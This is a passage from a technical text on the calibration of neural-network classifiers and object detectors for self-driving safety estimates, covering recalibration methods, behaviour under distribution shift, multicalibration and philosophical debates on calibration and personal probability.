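Image classifiers usually learn by minimizing log loss. Log loss is a proper score, so its average over the whole population of images is lowest when the network outputs the true probabilities. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that a network trained this way may still be miscalibrated. One reason is that training minimizes the loss only on a finite sample of images.

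Suppose the lane is blocked in 80 percent of images of a certain kind. Each training image is labeled either blocked or clear, and a large network can memorize these labels. It then gives each image's label a probability near 1, so its training loss is near 0. A network that gave "blocked" a probability of 0.8 on all of these images would have a training loss of 0.50. On new images of this kind, the memorizing network still outputs probabilities near 1 but is often wrong.

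Log loss rewards higher confidence even after a network classifies every training image correctly. For each state s, a network computes a number z(s), called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities with the softmax function:

b(s) = exp( z(s) ) / Σ exp( z(s′) ), summed over all states s′.

If the true state has the highest logit in every training image, each doubling of all the logits raises the true state's probability and so lowers the training loss.

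Methods that hold confidence down during training can overshoot. Label smoothing, one of the most popular, replaces the label (1 for the true state, 0 for the others) with

(1 − λ) · label + λ / K,

where K is the number of states and λ is a small number. With two states and λ = 0.05, the network learns to output 0.975 and 0.025 instead of 1 and 0. Even a network that learned this perfectly would never give "blocked" a probability below 0.025. With the braking threshold of 0.02 from the earlier example, the car would brake at every moment.

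### Overconfident and underconfident networks

In 2017, Guo and colleagues linked the overconfidence of the more accurate networks of the time to changes in network size, normalization of internal signals, and regularization, but did not explain why these changes had that effect. By contrast, *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), by Minderer and colleagues, found that the most accurate newer image classifiers were also well calibrated, even on images unlike their training data. Size and amount of training did not fully explain why some families of networks were better calibrated, so the paper suggested that architecture also played a part. Vision Transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches instead of using convolutions, the small sliding filters of earlier networks, were among the best calibrated. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023)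 noted that the literature had not reached a consensus.

*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three older and three newer networks on ImageNet. The newer ones were more accurate but had larger calibration errors, because they were underconfident. ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, was 86.2 percent accurate, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.094. A Vision Transformer was 81.8 percent accurate, with an ECE of 0.038.

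They also tested the networks on 95 sets of artificially corrupted images and on two collections of harder photographs. On one of these collections, the ECE of the older networks rose by 0.016 to 0.051, while that of the newer ones fell by 0.022 to 0.037. Distribution shift usually raises confidence relative to accuracy, which partly cancelled the newer networks' initial underconfidence without making their confidence a better predictor of their errors.

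The pattern did not hold for medical images. Hekler and colleagues retrained four of the networks on ultrasound scans, chest X-rays, photographs of skin lesions and retinal scans. Convolutional networks were now the best calibrated, and calibration error again rose with classification error. They suspect that the earlier robustness came from training on huge numbers of similar photographs, but they did not test this.

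Classifiers that are well calibrated on clean satellite images can become badly miscalibrated when the images are degraded. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested 16 image encoders, 15 of them pretrained networks and one a baseline with random filters, training only a simple classifier on top of each. On clean images, average ECE was below 0.04 both for the networks pretrained on satellite data and for those pretrained on ordinary photographs. They then added artificial clouds, sensor noise or motion blur at five levels of severity. At the third level of cloud, all encoders but one had an ECE above 0.2, and average accuracy had fallen from 84 to 34 percent. Almost all the classifiers were overconfident. Knowing which was best calibrated on clean images barely helped predict which would be best calibrated under cloud.

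So neither a network's age nor its accuracy shows whether it is overconfident or underconfident. Engineers have to measure this on images from the place and conditions where they will use it. These ECEs also measure calibration only for the most probable state, so a network with a low ECE may still lack the per-state or full calibration that a safety monitor needs.

### Temperature scaling

Recalibration adjusts a trained network's probabilities with a function fitted on held-out labelled data. In the simplest method, temperature scaling, one divides all the logits by the same positive number T before applying the softmax function. For a network with the logits (2, 1, 0), this gives:

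| Temperature | First state | Second state | Third state |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 0.5 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| T = 1 (unchanged) | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| T = 2 | 0.506 | 0.307 | 0.186 |

A temperature above 1 makes an overconfident network less confident, and a temperature below 1 makes an underconfident network more confident. Neither changes how the states rank by probability, so accuracy stays the same.

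Engineers choose the T with the lowest log loss on the held-out data. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero shows what this choice achieves. At the best temperature,

average of Σ b(s) · z(s) = average of z(x),

where x is the true state. In words, the average logit that the beliefs predict equals the average logit of the states that were true. This is one equation about one average, whereas full calibration requires agreement for every belief separately.

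Temperature scaling, which takes only one equation, often removes much of the calibration error in top-state confidence on familiar images. Hekler and colleagues fitted the temperature T on a tenth of the ImageNet validation images and reduced ECE from 0.094 to 0.016 for ConvNeXt and from 0.038 to 0.021 for the Vision Transformer.

But a single temperature cannot correct errors that differ by state. Suppose a network gives "vehicle" a probability of 0.8 half the time and "person" 0.8 the other half, with 0.1 for each of the other two states. A vehicle is present in 90 percent of the first group, and a person in 60 percent of the second. The top state is therefore correct 75 percent of the time, so the best temperature, about 1.16, lowers every 0.8 to 0.75. The top-state ECE falls from 0.05 to zero, but the probability of a vehicle in the first group is now too low by 0.15 instead of 0.10,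 and the probability of a person in the second is still too high by 0.15.

### What other methods can correct

More flexible methods can correct more kinds of error, but they have more numbers to fit and so need more data.

| Method | What it does | Numbers to fit for K states | What it can correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | Divides all logits by one number | 1 | Over- or underconfidence shared by all states |
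| Platt scaling | Multiplies the logit of one state against the rest and adds an offset | 2 per state | Also a wrong base rate |
| Vector scaling | Gives each state's logit its own factor and offset | 2K | Errors that differ by state |
| Matrix scaling | Replaces each logit with a weighted sum of all of them, plus an offset | K² + K | Also regular confusion between particular states |
| Isotonic regression | Maps a probability through a step function that never falls | As many steps as the data support | Errors whose direction changes along the scale |
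| Ensemble | Averages the probabilities of several networks | None, but there are several networks to train | Errors that vary from one network to the next |

Vector scaling works in the example above. If the logits are (0, 2.08, 0) and (0, 0, 2.08) in the order clear, vehicle and person, multiplying the "vehicle" logit by 1.39 and the "person" logit by 0.53 gives top probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* describes vector scaling as a middle ground between a single temperature and more expressive methods.

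The offset in Platt scaling matters when the base rate changes. With two states, temperature scaling always leaves a probability of 0.5 at 0.5. If engineers train a network on equal numbers of blocked and clear lanes and then use it where a tenth of lanes are blocked, a 0.5 probability that a lane is blocked should become 0.1. An offset of −2.2 makes this correction by dividing the odds by 9.

Isotonic regression assumes only that the true frequency never falls as the model's output rises. However, it can produce probabilities of exactly 0. For example, if there was no obstacle at any of the 200 held-out moments with the lowest outputs, it sets their probability to 0, although the data rule out only frequencies above about 1.5 percent. With three or more states, engineers usually apply it to each state separately, so the results no longer sum to 1, and rescaling them can undo part of the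 correction.

None of these single-network methods repairs the six-belief estimator that was the counterexample to the monitor's theorem. The estimator is already calibrated for each state, so per-state isotonic regression changes nothing. Matrix scaling can use the whole belief, but it also leaves the beliefs unchanged, even with unlimited data. Three of the six beliefs overstate "clear" and three understate it. For every state, the two groups contain the same probabilities (0.1, 0.3 and 0.6), so any weighted sum of their logarithms has the same average in both groups. Small changes to the fitted weights therefore can't lower the log loss, and because the loss is convex in those weights, larger changes can't either.

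Recalibrating the monitor's own output works here. Across the six beliefs, the true probability of safety never falls as the monitor's estimate rises, so isotonic regression with enough data recovers the true probabilities exactly. Engineers who know which number a decision depends on should therefore recalibrate that number as well as the belief. The correction has to be refitted if the table of safety probabilities changes.

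### When conditions change

A recalibration function describes how stated probabilities relate to true ones in the data used to fit it. Hekler and colleagues fitted such functions on normal images and applied them to corrupted ones. The functions improved calibration when the corruption was mild, but for EVA, one of the newer networks, temperature scaling raised the ECE by 0.018 at the fourth of five severity levels and by 0.034 at the fifth.

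Recalibration removes underconfidence that would otherwise offset the effect of the shift. Suppose a network's average confidence on normal images is 75 percent and its accuracy is 85 percent, and both fall to 70 percent in fog. The raw network then looks calibrated on average in fog, but if recalibration had raised its confidence by about 10 points throughout, it would be overconfident by that much. The raw network's good result in fog is a coincidence, though, and would not hold under a different kind of shift. Even under severe shifts, the newer networks had lower ECEs than the older ones after recalibration.

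Artificial corruptions may also be a poor guide to real changes. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues therefore trained 420 networks for eight tasks with natural shifts, such as mammograms from a different scanner or wildlife photographs from different places (*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, 2025). They compared five ways of training and ten ways of recalibrating. Networks that started from large general-purpose image models were better calibrated under shift than networks trained from scratch, whatever the method.

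After recalibration, the training method made little difference. Without recalibration, combining label smoothing with a penalty for very uneven probabilities gave the best results under shift. For networks trained from scratch, the combination gave the lowest ECE on seven of the eight tasks.

For single networks, adding photographs of textures, unrelated to any of the tasks, to the recalibration data helped most. With about a tenth as many of these as normal images, calibration under shift improved on all eight tasks. Temperature scaling with the extra images did at least as well as a more elaborate method designed for shift. But calibration on normal images often got worse, probably because the extra images make the network less confident everywhere. An engineer who uses them accepts some underconfidence on normal images to reduce overconfidence on shifted ones.

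Ensembles of three networks were better calibrated under shift than their members. An ensemble lowers confidence on the particular images where its members disagree, which a single temperature cannot do, but it cannot correct a mistake that all the members share. Roschewitz and colleagues also found that recalibrating each network before averaging gave better calibration under shift, while recalibrating the average was better on normal images. A plausible explanation is that averaging calibrated networks tends to make the result underconfident, which offsets some of the overconfidence that a shift adds. For example, if two networks have independent evidence for a blocked lane and each gives a probability of 0.8, starting from even odds, the correct probability is 0.94 but the average is 0.8.

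In the satellite study, neither temperature scaling nor ensembles counteracted the effect of the corruptions. The ensemble members differed only in their final classifier, so they shared an encoder and its mistakes, which may be why averaging helped less than it did for Roschewitz and colleagues. Lehmann and colleagues also replaced the final classifier with a Gaussian process, which represents a range of possible functions instead of a single one. This roughly halved the ECE under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images.

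### Object detectors

A car's camera software is more often an object detector than a classifier. A detector outputs a list of boxes, each with a class and a score between 0 and 1. Testers check the scores with the detection ECE, which compares them with precision, the share of boxes that match a real object. It covers only the boxes the detector reports. If a street has 100 pedestrians and a detector reports 50 boxes with a score of 0.9, of which 45 are right, its detection ECE is zero although it missed 55 people.

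*Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) also uses a version that takes position into account. A correct box has a quality of 1 if its centre is exactly right, 0.75 if it is half a metre off, and 0 at two metres. False alarms also have a quality of 0. The detector's confidence score should then match the average quality of the boxes given that score.

The result also depends on which boxes the test includes. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) summarizes two papers on this. Oksuz and colleagues (2023) argued that testers should evaluate a detector at the score threshold it will use on the road. At that threshold, one detector they tested on unfamiliar road scenes missed 58 percent of the objects, while 13 percent of its boxes were wrong. Kuzucu and colleagues (2024) showed that common test procedures measure calibration and accuracy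 on different sets of boxes, and proposed measuring both on the boxes above the threshold. On street scenes with artificial fog, isotonic regression reduced the position-aware calibration error from 0.185 to 0.100, but the fog still made the boxes less accurate.

Low-scoring boxes can make a detector look well calibrated. Suppose an image yields 140 false boxes with scores of 0.01 and ten boxes with scores of 0.9, of which five are correct. The scores of those ten boxes exceed their accuracy by 0.4, but the ECE is only (140 × 0.01 + 10 × 0.4) / 150 = 0.036. Such a mix is plausible, since the detector that Taylor and colleagues used returned about 150 boxes per image with a minimum score of 0.001.

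In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on about 12,400 clear-day images and tested them in fog, rain, snow and darkness. Accuracy hardly changed in fog but fell by 50 to 63 percent at night.

| Detector | ECE, clear day | ECE, night | Loss of accuracy at night |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 0.016 | 0.014 | 58% |
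| YOLOv8m | 0.020 | 0.014 | 53% |
| YOLO11m | 0.021 | 0.014 | 54% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.202 | 0.256 | 50% |
| DETR | 0.438 | 0.579 | 63% |

The three YOLO detectors lost more than half their accuracy at night, but their ECE improved slightly because it did not reflect that they were finding fewer objects. DETR's large errors may be due more to this training run than to its design, since its accuracy was less than half that of the best detector even in clear weather.

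### Recalibrating detectors class by class

Object detectors are a clear example of models whose errors differ by state. Beemelmanns and colleagues recalibrated two 3D object detectors, one using six cameras and the other using lidar, a laser scanner. They fitted on 40 percent of the validation data, tested on the rest, and averaged the error over the ten classes so that rare ones counted equally. They also tested, without refitting, on versions of the data with ten kinds of corruption, such as snow. The table gives the detection ECE.

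| Recalibration | Cameras | Lidar | Cameras, corrupted | Lidar, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.086 | 0.155 | 0.130 | 0.225 |
| One temperature for all classes | 0.079 | 0.101 | 0.123 | 0.158 |
| One temperature per class | 0.053 | 0.078 | 0.103 | 0.134 |
| Isotonic regression per class | 0.030 | 0.019 | 0.074 | 0.071 |
| Isotonic regression per class, density-aware | 0.030 | 0.018 | 0.072 | 0.069 |

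Temperature scaling with one temperature for all classes barely improved the camera detector's calibration, because different classes needed different corrections. Isotonic regression for each class removed most of the calibration error on normal data and, in this study, about half or more on corrupted data.

### Adjusting confidence to signs of shift

The last row of the table adds the paper's own idea. An ordinary recalibration function treats a box in a snowstorm like any other box with the same score. The density-aware version also measures how much the detector's internal description of an object resembles those of correct detections in the training data, and uses this to adjust the probability. For temperature scaling, the temperature becomes

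T · (1 + γ · tanh( a · d )),

where d measures how typical the description is, a is fitted on normal data, and γ limits the size of the change.

The extra gain over per-class isotonic regression was small under corruption. It was larger when the researchers trained and recalibrated the camera detector in Boston and tested it in Singapore, where the ECE fell from 0.051 to 0.036. The correction for unusual objects is learned only from the mildly unusual ones in the normal data, so it must extrapolate to stranger ones.

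Mao and colleagues use the same principle to predict the safety of their small physical car from its camera image. Their temperature is

T · exp( w₁ · ρ + w₂ · δ ),

where ρ measures how poorly a network trained on normal images reconstructs the current one, and δ measures how unusual the car's motion and commands are. Both lie between 0 and 1. If w₁ is 1, an image with ρ = 1 and δ = 0 has a temperature about 2.7 times the normal one, which turns a probability of 0.95 into 0.75 if T is 1. The researchers fitted the weights with artificial disturbances, such as fog and pixelation, and tested on real ones of other kinds. Ordinary temperature scaling had an average ECE of 0.218 under these disturbances, compared with 0.116 for this method.

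The transfer from artificial to real disturbances rests on two assumptions that Mao and colleagues state. The first is that the measures never fall as a disturbance gets worse. The second is that, given the measures and the raw probability, the chance of staying safe does not depend on the kind of disturbance. The second assumption may fail. For example, a uniform grey haze and a patch of glare that hides the edge of the track might be equally hard to reconstruct, but the glare is more dangerous. The consistent improvement across four disturbances supports the assumptions only indirectly, and it comes from one car on one track. The weights also cannot be negative, so a disturbance can only lower confidence, which is the wrong correction for a network that is underconfident when conditions change.

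Any method of this kind works only if the shift changes what the method measures. In the satellite study, corruption changed the internal representations of networks pretrained on satellite data less than those of the other networks, although both groups lost equal amounts of information about the correct class. Lehmann and colleagues hypothesize that this smaller change is why the satellite-pretrained networks stayed confident. If they are right, a method that looks for unusual representations would work worst on the networks that most need it.

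### The probability that an area is empty

A state estimator for the lane has to give a probability to "clear", but a detector outputs no score for a place where it found nothing. One alternative is segmentation, in which a network gives each pixel a probability of being road. Multiplying these probabilities over an area would give the probability that the whole area is road if the pixels were independent, but a network that is wrong about one pixel is usually wrong about its neighbours. The product for 1,000 pixels at 0.999 each is 0.37, even if such areas are almost always clear.

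Riedlinger, Maag and Gottschalk (2025), in *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space*, train a network to output the density of object centres at each point of the image. Adding up the density over an area A gives Λ(A), the expected number of centres in it. In a Poisson process, the standard model of randomly scattered points, the probability that there are none is

P( no centre in A ) = exp( −Λ(A) ).

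If the expected number of objects in a region is 0.02, the probability that the region is empty is 0.98. The training loss is the total density over the whole image minus the sum of the log density at the real object centres. The first term penalizes any density in empty areas, so the network learns from those areas too.

The researchers tested this on street scenes from German cities, with 50 randomly placed boxes in each of 500 images. For boxes of 1,000 pixels, one network had an ECE of 0.0029 with the new method and 0.2245 with segmentation. Even after recalibration, the segmentation network's error was at least ten times that of the new method, because adjusting pixels individually doesn't make them independent. When the researchers used two standard detectors in the same way, treating locations as independent, the ECE was 0.99.

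The ECE of 0.99 also shows that the test was easy, because it can arise only if almost every box had the same answer and the detectors were almost certain of the opposite. Small random boxes on a street scene rarely contain the centre of an object, so an estimator that always reported a 0.99 probability of "empty" would also have had an ECE near zero. The method's detection performance is better evidence that the densities are informative. It found objects reasonably well, with an average precision of 49 to 55 percent compared with 59 percent for a standard detector.

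An area can contain most of a lorry without containing its centre. Riedlinger and colleagues therefore also computed the probability that no object's box overlaps the area, which is closer to what a driver needs. The ECE of this probability was between 0.07 and 0.11 for areas of 1,000 pixels, about 30 to 55 times as high as for the centre-based probability. On drone images, it reached 0.23 for the smallest areas. The objects in the street data are people and vehicles, so even a perfect estimate would not cover other obstacles, such as a fallen tree.

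### Missed objects and lost information

A simpler estimate of the risk in an apparently empty lane needs only the detector's error rates. Suppose a person is in the lane 4 percent of the time and the detector reports one by mistake in 5 percent of clear lanes. In the bad-weather study, Faster R-CNN missed 41 percent of people on clear days and 61 percent at night. If those rates applied to people in the lane, the probability of a person when the detector reports nothing would be

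0.04 × 0.41 / (0.04 × 0.41 + 0.96 × 0.95) = 0.018

by day and 0.026 at night. With a braking threshold of 0.02, the car should drive on by day and brake at night, although the detector's output is the same. Recalibrating the scores of reported boxes would not reveal this, because there is no box to recalibrate.

Lowering the score threshold lets a detector find some of the objects it missed, but it also produces more false alarms. Taylor and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each kind of weather so that a detector would miss no more than 20 percent of objects. In real fog, rain, snow and sand, the detector then produced 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image. On night-time images from another collection, it produced 43 to 117 per image, while a threshold chosen on clear days missed 28 to 36 percent of objects. Even with the minimum score at 0.001, the detector never found 11 to 18 percent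 of the objects, so changing the threshold could not have recovered them.

Their alternative is to state how many false alarms, λ, are worth accepting to avoid one miss. Keeping a box that is real with probability p adds 1 − p false alarms on average, and dropping it adds p misses, which count as λ · p false alarms. One should therefore keep the box if p is at least 1 / (1 + λ), which is 0.091 for λ = 10. The rule needs calibrated probabilities, which a second model computes from the detector's outputs. The ECE of these probabilities was 0.0011 on new images from the collection used for fitting. In real fog from another collection, however, 17 percent of the boxes with computed probabilities near 0.091 were real, so the rule would have dropped boxes worth keeping.

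Bad conditions can also remove the information needed to tell states apart. Scaling by a single temperature keeps the order of a two-state estimator's probabilities, so it cannot improve the AUC, which measures how well the estimates separate safe moments from unsafe ones. For the small car, the original predictor's AUC averaged 0.944 under normal conditions and 0.676 in darkness. For predictions 50 frames ahead in darkness, it was 0.547, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. The car was safe in 63 percent of the dark frames, so a perfectly calibrated estimate with so little information would be close to 0.63 for almost every image, whether or not the car was about to leave the track.

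## Does good calibration justify confidence in a single case?

Suppose an estimator always gives a probability of 0.9 that the lane is clear. In clear air, which occurs 80 percent of the time, the lane is clear 98 percent of the time. In fog, which occurs the other 20 percent, it is clear only 58 percent of the time. The lane is therefore clear 90 percent of the time overall (0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.58 = 0.9), so this base-rate estimator is fully calibrated even though its probability is far too high in fog.

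The error can lead to bad decisions. Suppose a slow delivery robot incurs a loss of 5 for a collision and 1 for a stop. At a stated obstacle probability of 0.1, driving on has an expected loss of 0.5, so the robot never stops. In fog, where an obstacle is present in 42% of these cases, its average loss is 5 × 0.42 = 2.1, about twice the loss from stopping.

Calibration supports a confidence of 0.9 for someone who knows only that the moment comes from this population, but not for someone who can also see the fog.

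### The reference-class problem

Philosophers use the term "direct inference" for reasoning from the frequency of a feature in a class to its probability in a single case. Thorn's *On the Preference for More Specific Reference Classes* describes a form in which one premise places the case in a reference class and another gives the frequency of the feature in that class. The conclusion adopts this frequency as the probability that the case has the feature. The difficulty is that every case belongs to many classes with different frequencies.

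Suppose that half the fog is thin and half is thick, and that the lane is clear 80 percent of the time in thin fog and 36 percent in thick fog. Three estimators receive the same image of thick fog. One ignores the weather and gives "clear" a probability of 0.9, one only detects fog and gives 0.58, and one measures the fog's thickness and gives 0.36. All three are calibrated, because each reports the true frequency in the class to which it assigns the image. Van Fraassen (1983) proved in *Calibration* that this holds for any way of dividing the cases into classes, long before Vaicenavicius and colleagues used the same result to construct calibrated classifiers.

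The narrowest class gives the best of these three numbers, 0.36. But narrowing the class further eventually leaves too little data to estimate a frequency, and the narrowest possible class contains only the moment itself, so its frequency is 0 or 1. Classes can also overlap without either containing the other. If the lane is clear 58 percent of the time in fog and 99 percent of the time on a certain bridge, these two figures do not determine how often it is clear on the bridge in fog.

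### Multicalibration

A partial remedy is to require calibration within many classes at once. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced this requirement, multicalibration, in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017), as a protection against risk scores that are too high for one group of people and too low for another. For the lane, the condition is

P( x = clear | b(clear) = p, moment in G ) = p, for every p and every group G on a chosen list.

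The groups may overlap, so "fog", "night" and "wet road" can all be on the list. The 0.9 estimator fails if the list includes fog.

The algorithm looks for a group in which the predictions are wrong and corrects them there. *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) gives one version. For each combination of a group and a probability bin, the algorithm computes the same weighted gap that Dai and colleagues used to measure multicalibration error. If this gap is at least 3ε/5, where ε is the tolerated error, the algorithm moves the predictions in that combination by ε/5 in the right direction, then searches again. With enough data, each correction reduces the mean squared difference between the predictions and the true probabilities by an amount proportional to ε², so the process must end.

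With the groups "fog" and "clear air", exact frequencies and ε = 0.05, the algorithm moves the predictions in steps of 0.01, raising the one for clear air from 0.90 to 0.95 and lowering the one for fog from 0.90 to 0.72. It stops there, although the true frequency in fog is 0.58, because fog's share of moments times the remaining gap is 0.2 × 0.14 = 0.028, which is below the limit of 0.03. Under this rule, predictions for a condition that covers less than 3 percent of moments could be wrong by any amount without triggering a correction. Engineers who care about rare conditions therefore need a much smaller ε, or a limit on the gap within each group that does not depend on the group's size.

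Long lists of groups are cheap, but small groups are expensive. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give a simple upper bound on the number of samples, proportional to

log(number of groups) / (α⁶ · γ⁶),

where α is the tolerated error and γ is the share of the population in the smallest group. Going from a thousand groups to a million only doubles this bound, while halving γ multiplies it by 64. They then reduce the powers of α and γ with a more careful analysis. *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (2023) reduces the cost further by aiming directly for the ordinary condition. Earlier algorithms usually satisfied a stricter one along the way, with a guarantee at each level of the prediction. These figures are for two states, and as the work on low-degree multicalibration showed, the bounds can grow exponentially with the number of states.

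Calibration on any finite list of groups does not guarantee that the probability is right in a single case. An estimator that is calibrated in fog can still give 0.58 in both thin and thick fog, even if the true frequencies differ. Adding "thick fog" to the list leaves the same problem for thick fog at dawn. Every group large enough to test contains different cases, and multicalibration constrains only averages over them. Even in the simulated worlds of Dai and colleagues, the exact probability for a memo is conditional on the information in the memo, since the hidden facts would determine the outcome.

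### Calibration as a standard for personal probability

A personal probability is a degree of belief, such as a forecaster's 0.8 for rain tomorrow. Van Fraassen wanted to explain such beliefs in terms of frequencies without first solving the reference-class problem. He distinguished whether an attitude is reasonable when someone holds it from whether later events vindicate it. For probabilities, he took vindication to be calibration.

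This yields a minimal test of reasonableness. Probabilities are unreasonable if they could not be even approximately calibrated on any larger collection of similar questions. Van Fraassen proved that probabilities pass this test exactly when they obey the laws of probability. For instance, if someone gives "vehicle" 0.2, "person" 0.1 and "vehicle or person" 0.4, the frequencies in a set of moments can never match all three numbers. The frequencies of the first two states always add up to the frequency of "vehicle or person", so the three errors must total at least 0.1.

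The questions in the collection must be similar because easy questions could otherwise hide an absurd belief. A person might give both "rain" and "no rain" a probability of 1/6, then answer 1/6 to a thousand questions about whether a fair die will land on a given face, and their overall record would look well calibrated. Van Fraassen therefore allows a case to be added only if the person assigns it the same probabilities as the original case.

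He also shows that changing the reference class can make someone's probabilities inconsistent. A person asked about precipitation in Toronto consults an almanac and says 1/5. When asked about snow, the same person looks out at a cold, overcast December sky and says 1/3. Each answer may match the frequency in its class, but snow can't be more probable than precipitation. The test rules out this pair of answers but doesn't determine which class to use.

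For the same reason, the test gives little guidance in fog. An estimator can give "clear" a probability of 0.9, 0.58 or 0.1 and still pass, provided its other probabilities are consistent with that number. Van Fraassen accepts this because he thinks rationality limits opinion without singling out one correct opinion. He offers the test as a basic criterion and doesn't claim it is the only one.

In *The calibration question* (1984), Lad argued that a limiting frequency is irrelevant to judging the probability of any particular event. He treated calibration as a property of a person's whole body of opinion and showed that, in this sense, every coherent body of opinion is well calibrated.

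Seidenfeld raised a more practical objection in *Calibration, Coherence, and Scoring Rules* (1985). A forecaster who is scored on calibration over a short run has a reason to misstate their probabilities, because reporting the predictable frequency of a large class may score better than reporting the probability that fits the case at hand. In the fog example, a forecaster who knows the true frequencies faces ten moments, eight in clear air and two in fog. The score is the calibration part of the Brier score, computed from the observed frequencies, and lower is better.

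| Forecasts | Expected calibration score | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 in clear air, 0.58 in fog | 0.026 | 0.064 |
| 0.90 at every moment | 0.006 | 0.090 |

Ignoring the fog makes the expected calibration score four times better. With only two foggy moments, the lane is clear at none, one or both of them, so the observed frequency is never close to 0.58. The average over all ten moments is more predictable. Both calibration scores approach zero as the run gets longer, so the incentive to ignore the fog shrinks, but it always favours the less informative forecasts. A proper score such as the Brier score removes this incentive.

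### A coherent forecaster expects to be calibrated

Bayesians usually require only that probabilities be coherent, which means that they obey the laws of probability. In 1982, Dawid proved what coherence implies for a forecaster who gives a probability of rain each day, learns the outcome before making the next forecast, and always updates by the rules of probability. For any infinite set of test days chosen without looking ahead at their outcomes, this forecaster must assign probability 1 to the claim that the average forecast and the proportion of rainy days in that set will converge.

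The proof treats each error, the outcome minus the forecast, as the forecaster's gain in a bet. The forecaster considers every bet fair, because the forecast is their expected outcome given everything known so far. Over a long series of fair bets with bounded stakes, the average gain almost surely approaches zero.

The theorem describes the forecaster's opinion and doesn't guarantee that the forecasts will match what happens. Suppose the 0.9 estimator's complete opinion is that the lane is clear with probability 0.9 at each moment, independently of the other moments. Fog is visible before the outcome, so foggy moments are a permitted test set, and under this opinion the long-run frequency of a clear lane in fog is 0.9 with probability 1. Now suppose the lane is clear at 580 of 1,000 foggy moments, which is more than 33 standard deviations below the expected 900. A coherent update still leaves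 the forecast at 0.9, because the opinion treats past moments as irrelevant to the next.

A less rigid opinion can change with the data. With one standard starting point, the forecast after r clear lanes in n foggy moments is (r + 1) / (n + 2), which is 0.58 here. But this opinion also assigns probability 1 to its forecasts being calibrated in thick fog, where they will stay near 0.58 while the lane is clear 36 percent of the time.

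Dawid found it troubling that a coherent forecaster must give long-run miscalibration a probability of zero, since real forecasters are often miscalibrated and know it. This requirement conflicts with a principle he found compelling, a form of what Lindley called Cromwell's rule, that one should not give zero probability to something that could realistically happen. It also makes recalibration incoherent, because the forecaster already took the past record into account when settling on 0.9, and replacing that number because of the same record amounts to holding two opinions at once. Dawid concluded that people should treat their own probabilities as tentatively as they treat the output of a statistical system, and revise them when they clearly conflict with the facts, even though doing so is incoherent.

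Kadane replied that the theorem's forecaster is far removed from any human being. Such a forecaster would need to list everything they might ever learn, including future theories of meteorology, and decide in advance how to respond to each. Kadane saw nothing unreasonable in expecting to be calibrated in the infinitely distant future, and pointed out that no finite record can contradict a claim about a limit.

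The dilemma is much less serious for the estimator in a car. As Dawid noted, people use a constructed system only as long as it seems to work, and nobody has to adopt its probabilities as a complete opinion. Engineers can therefore recalibrate a Bayes filter without contradicting themselves. But the theorem implies that they cannot tell from a filter's own calculations that its models are wrong. Any filter that computes probabilities correctly from its models is calibrated according to those models, so engineers have to compare its probabilities with true states.

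### No fixed rule is calibrated on every sequence

Dawid doubted that any coherent forecaster would be calibrated whatever happened, but he did not rule it out. Oakes (1985) showed in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* that none could be. For any coherent forecaster, he defines weather that depends on the forecasts, so that the probability of rain always differs from the forecast. For example, it rains with probability 0.8 after a forecast of 0.3, and with probability 0.1 after a forecast of 0.9.

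A cruder adversary, one that makes it snow exactly when the forecast is below 0.5, is enough to make a forecaster miscalibrated. Snow then follows every low forecast and none of the high ones. In *Failure of Calibration Is Typical*, Belot (2013) calls a forecaster high-low calibrated if the errors average out to zero separately for forecasts below 0.5 and for the rest. He proves that every forecasting rule fails even this weak test on "typical" sequences, in the topological sense of the word.

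His proof uses a game in which two players take turns adding a finite string of days to a sequence. The first player tries to keep the forecasts calibrated, and the second tries to make them miscalibrated. However long the first player's string is, the second can respond with an even longer one in which it snows exactly when the forecast is below 0.5. This pushes the average error to at least 0.25 for either the low or the high forecasts. The second player can do this every turn, so the average error never settles at zero. Sequences on which the forecasts are miscalibrated count as typical because the second player can always win this game.

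Belot concludes that Bayesian rationality demands certainty of success at a task where success is rare. But in almost all of the sequences that are topologically typical, the share of snowy days keeps swinging between values near 0 and values near 1. Repeated tosses of a coin have zero probability of producing such a sequence. Which sequences count as negligible therefore depends on whether we judge by topology or by probability, and probability is the better guide for roads, where nothing is trying to defeat the estimator. The results still show that no rule of this kind can guarantee calibration without some assumption about the world.

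### Calibration without knowledge

Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster who may choose forecasts at random can come as close to calibration as desired on any sequence of outcomes. This holds even if an adversary who knows the forecaster's method and all past forecasts chooses the outcomes, as long as the adversary fixes each outcome before the forecaster draws the forecast for it.

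*Calibration*, a later review by Foster and Vohra (2011), gives a proof based on game theory. If the forecaster knew Nature's strategy, calibration would be easy, since they could compute the probability of rain each day and round it to the nearest value on a fine grid. The minimax theorem says that in a finite game where one player's loss is the other's gain, a player can do as well with a suitable random strategy as by knowing the opponent's strategy in advance. So some random strategy achieves the same calibration without knowledge of Nature's strategy. According to Hart's *Calibrated Forecasts* (2022), N³ periods are enough to guarantee an error of at most 1/N, so 8,000 periods are enough for an error of at most 0.05.

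The minimax argument does not specify the strategy, but a simple rule shows how an ignorant forecaster can be calibrated. The forecaster uses only the values 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1 and keeps a running total of the errors for each. A forecast of 0 can never be too high, and a forecast of 1 can never be too low. So there is always either a value whose errors sum to zero, which the forecaster then uses, or two neighbouring values where the lower has been too low on average so far and the upper too high.

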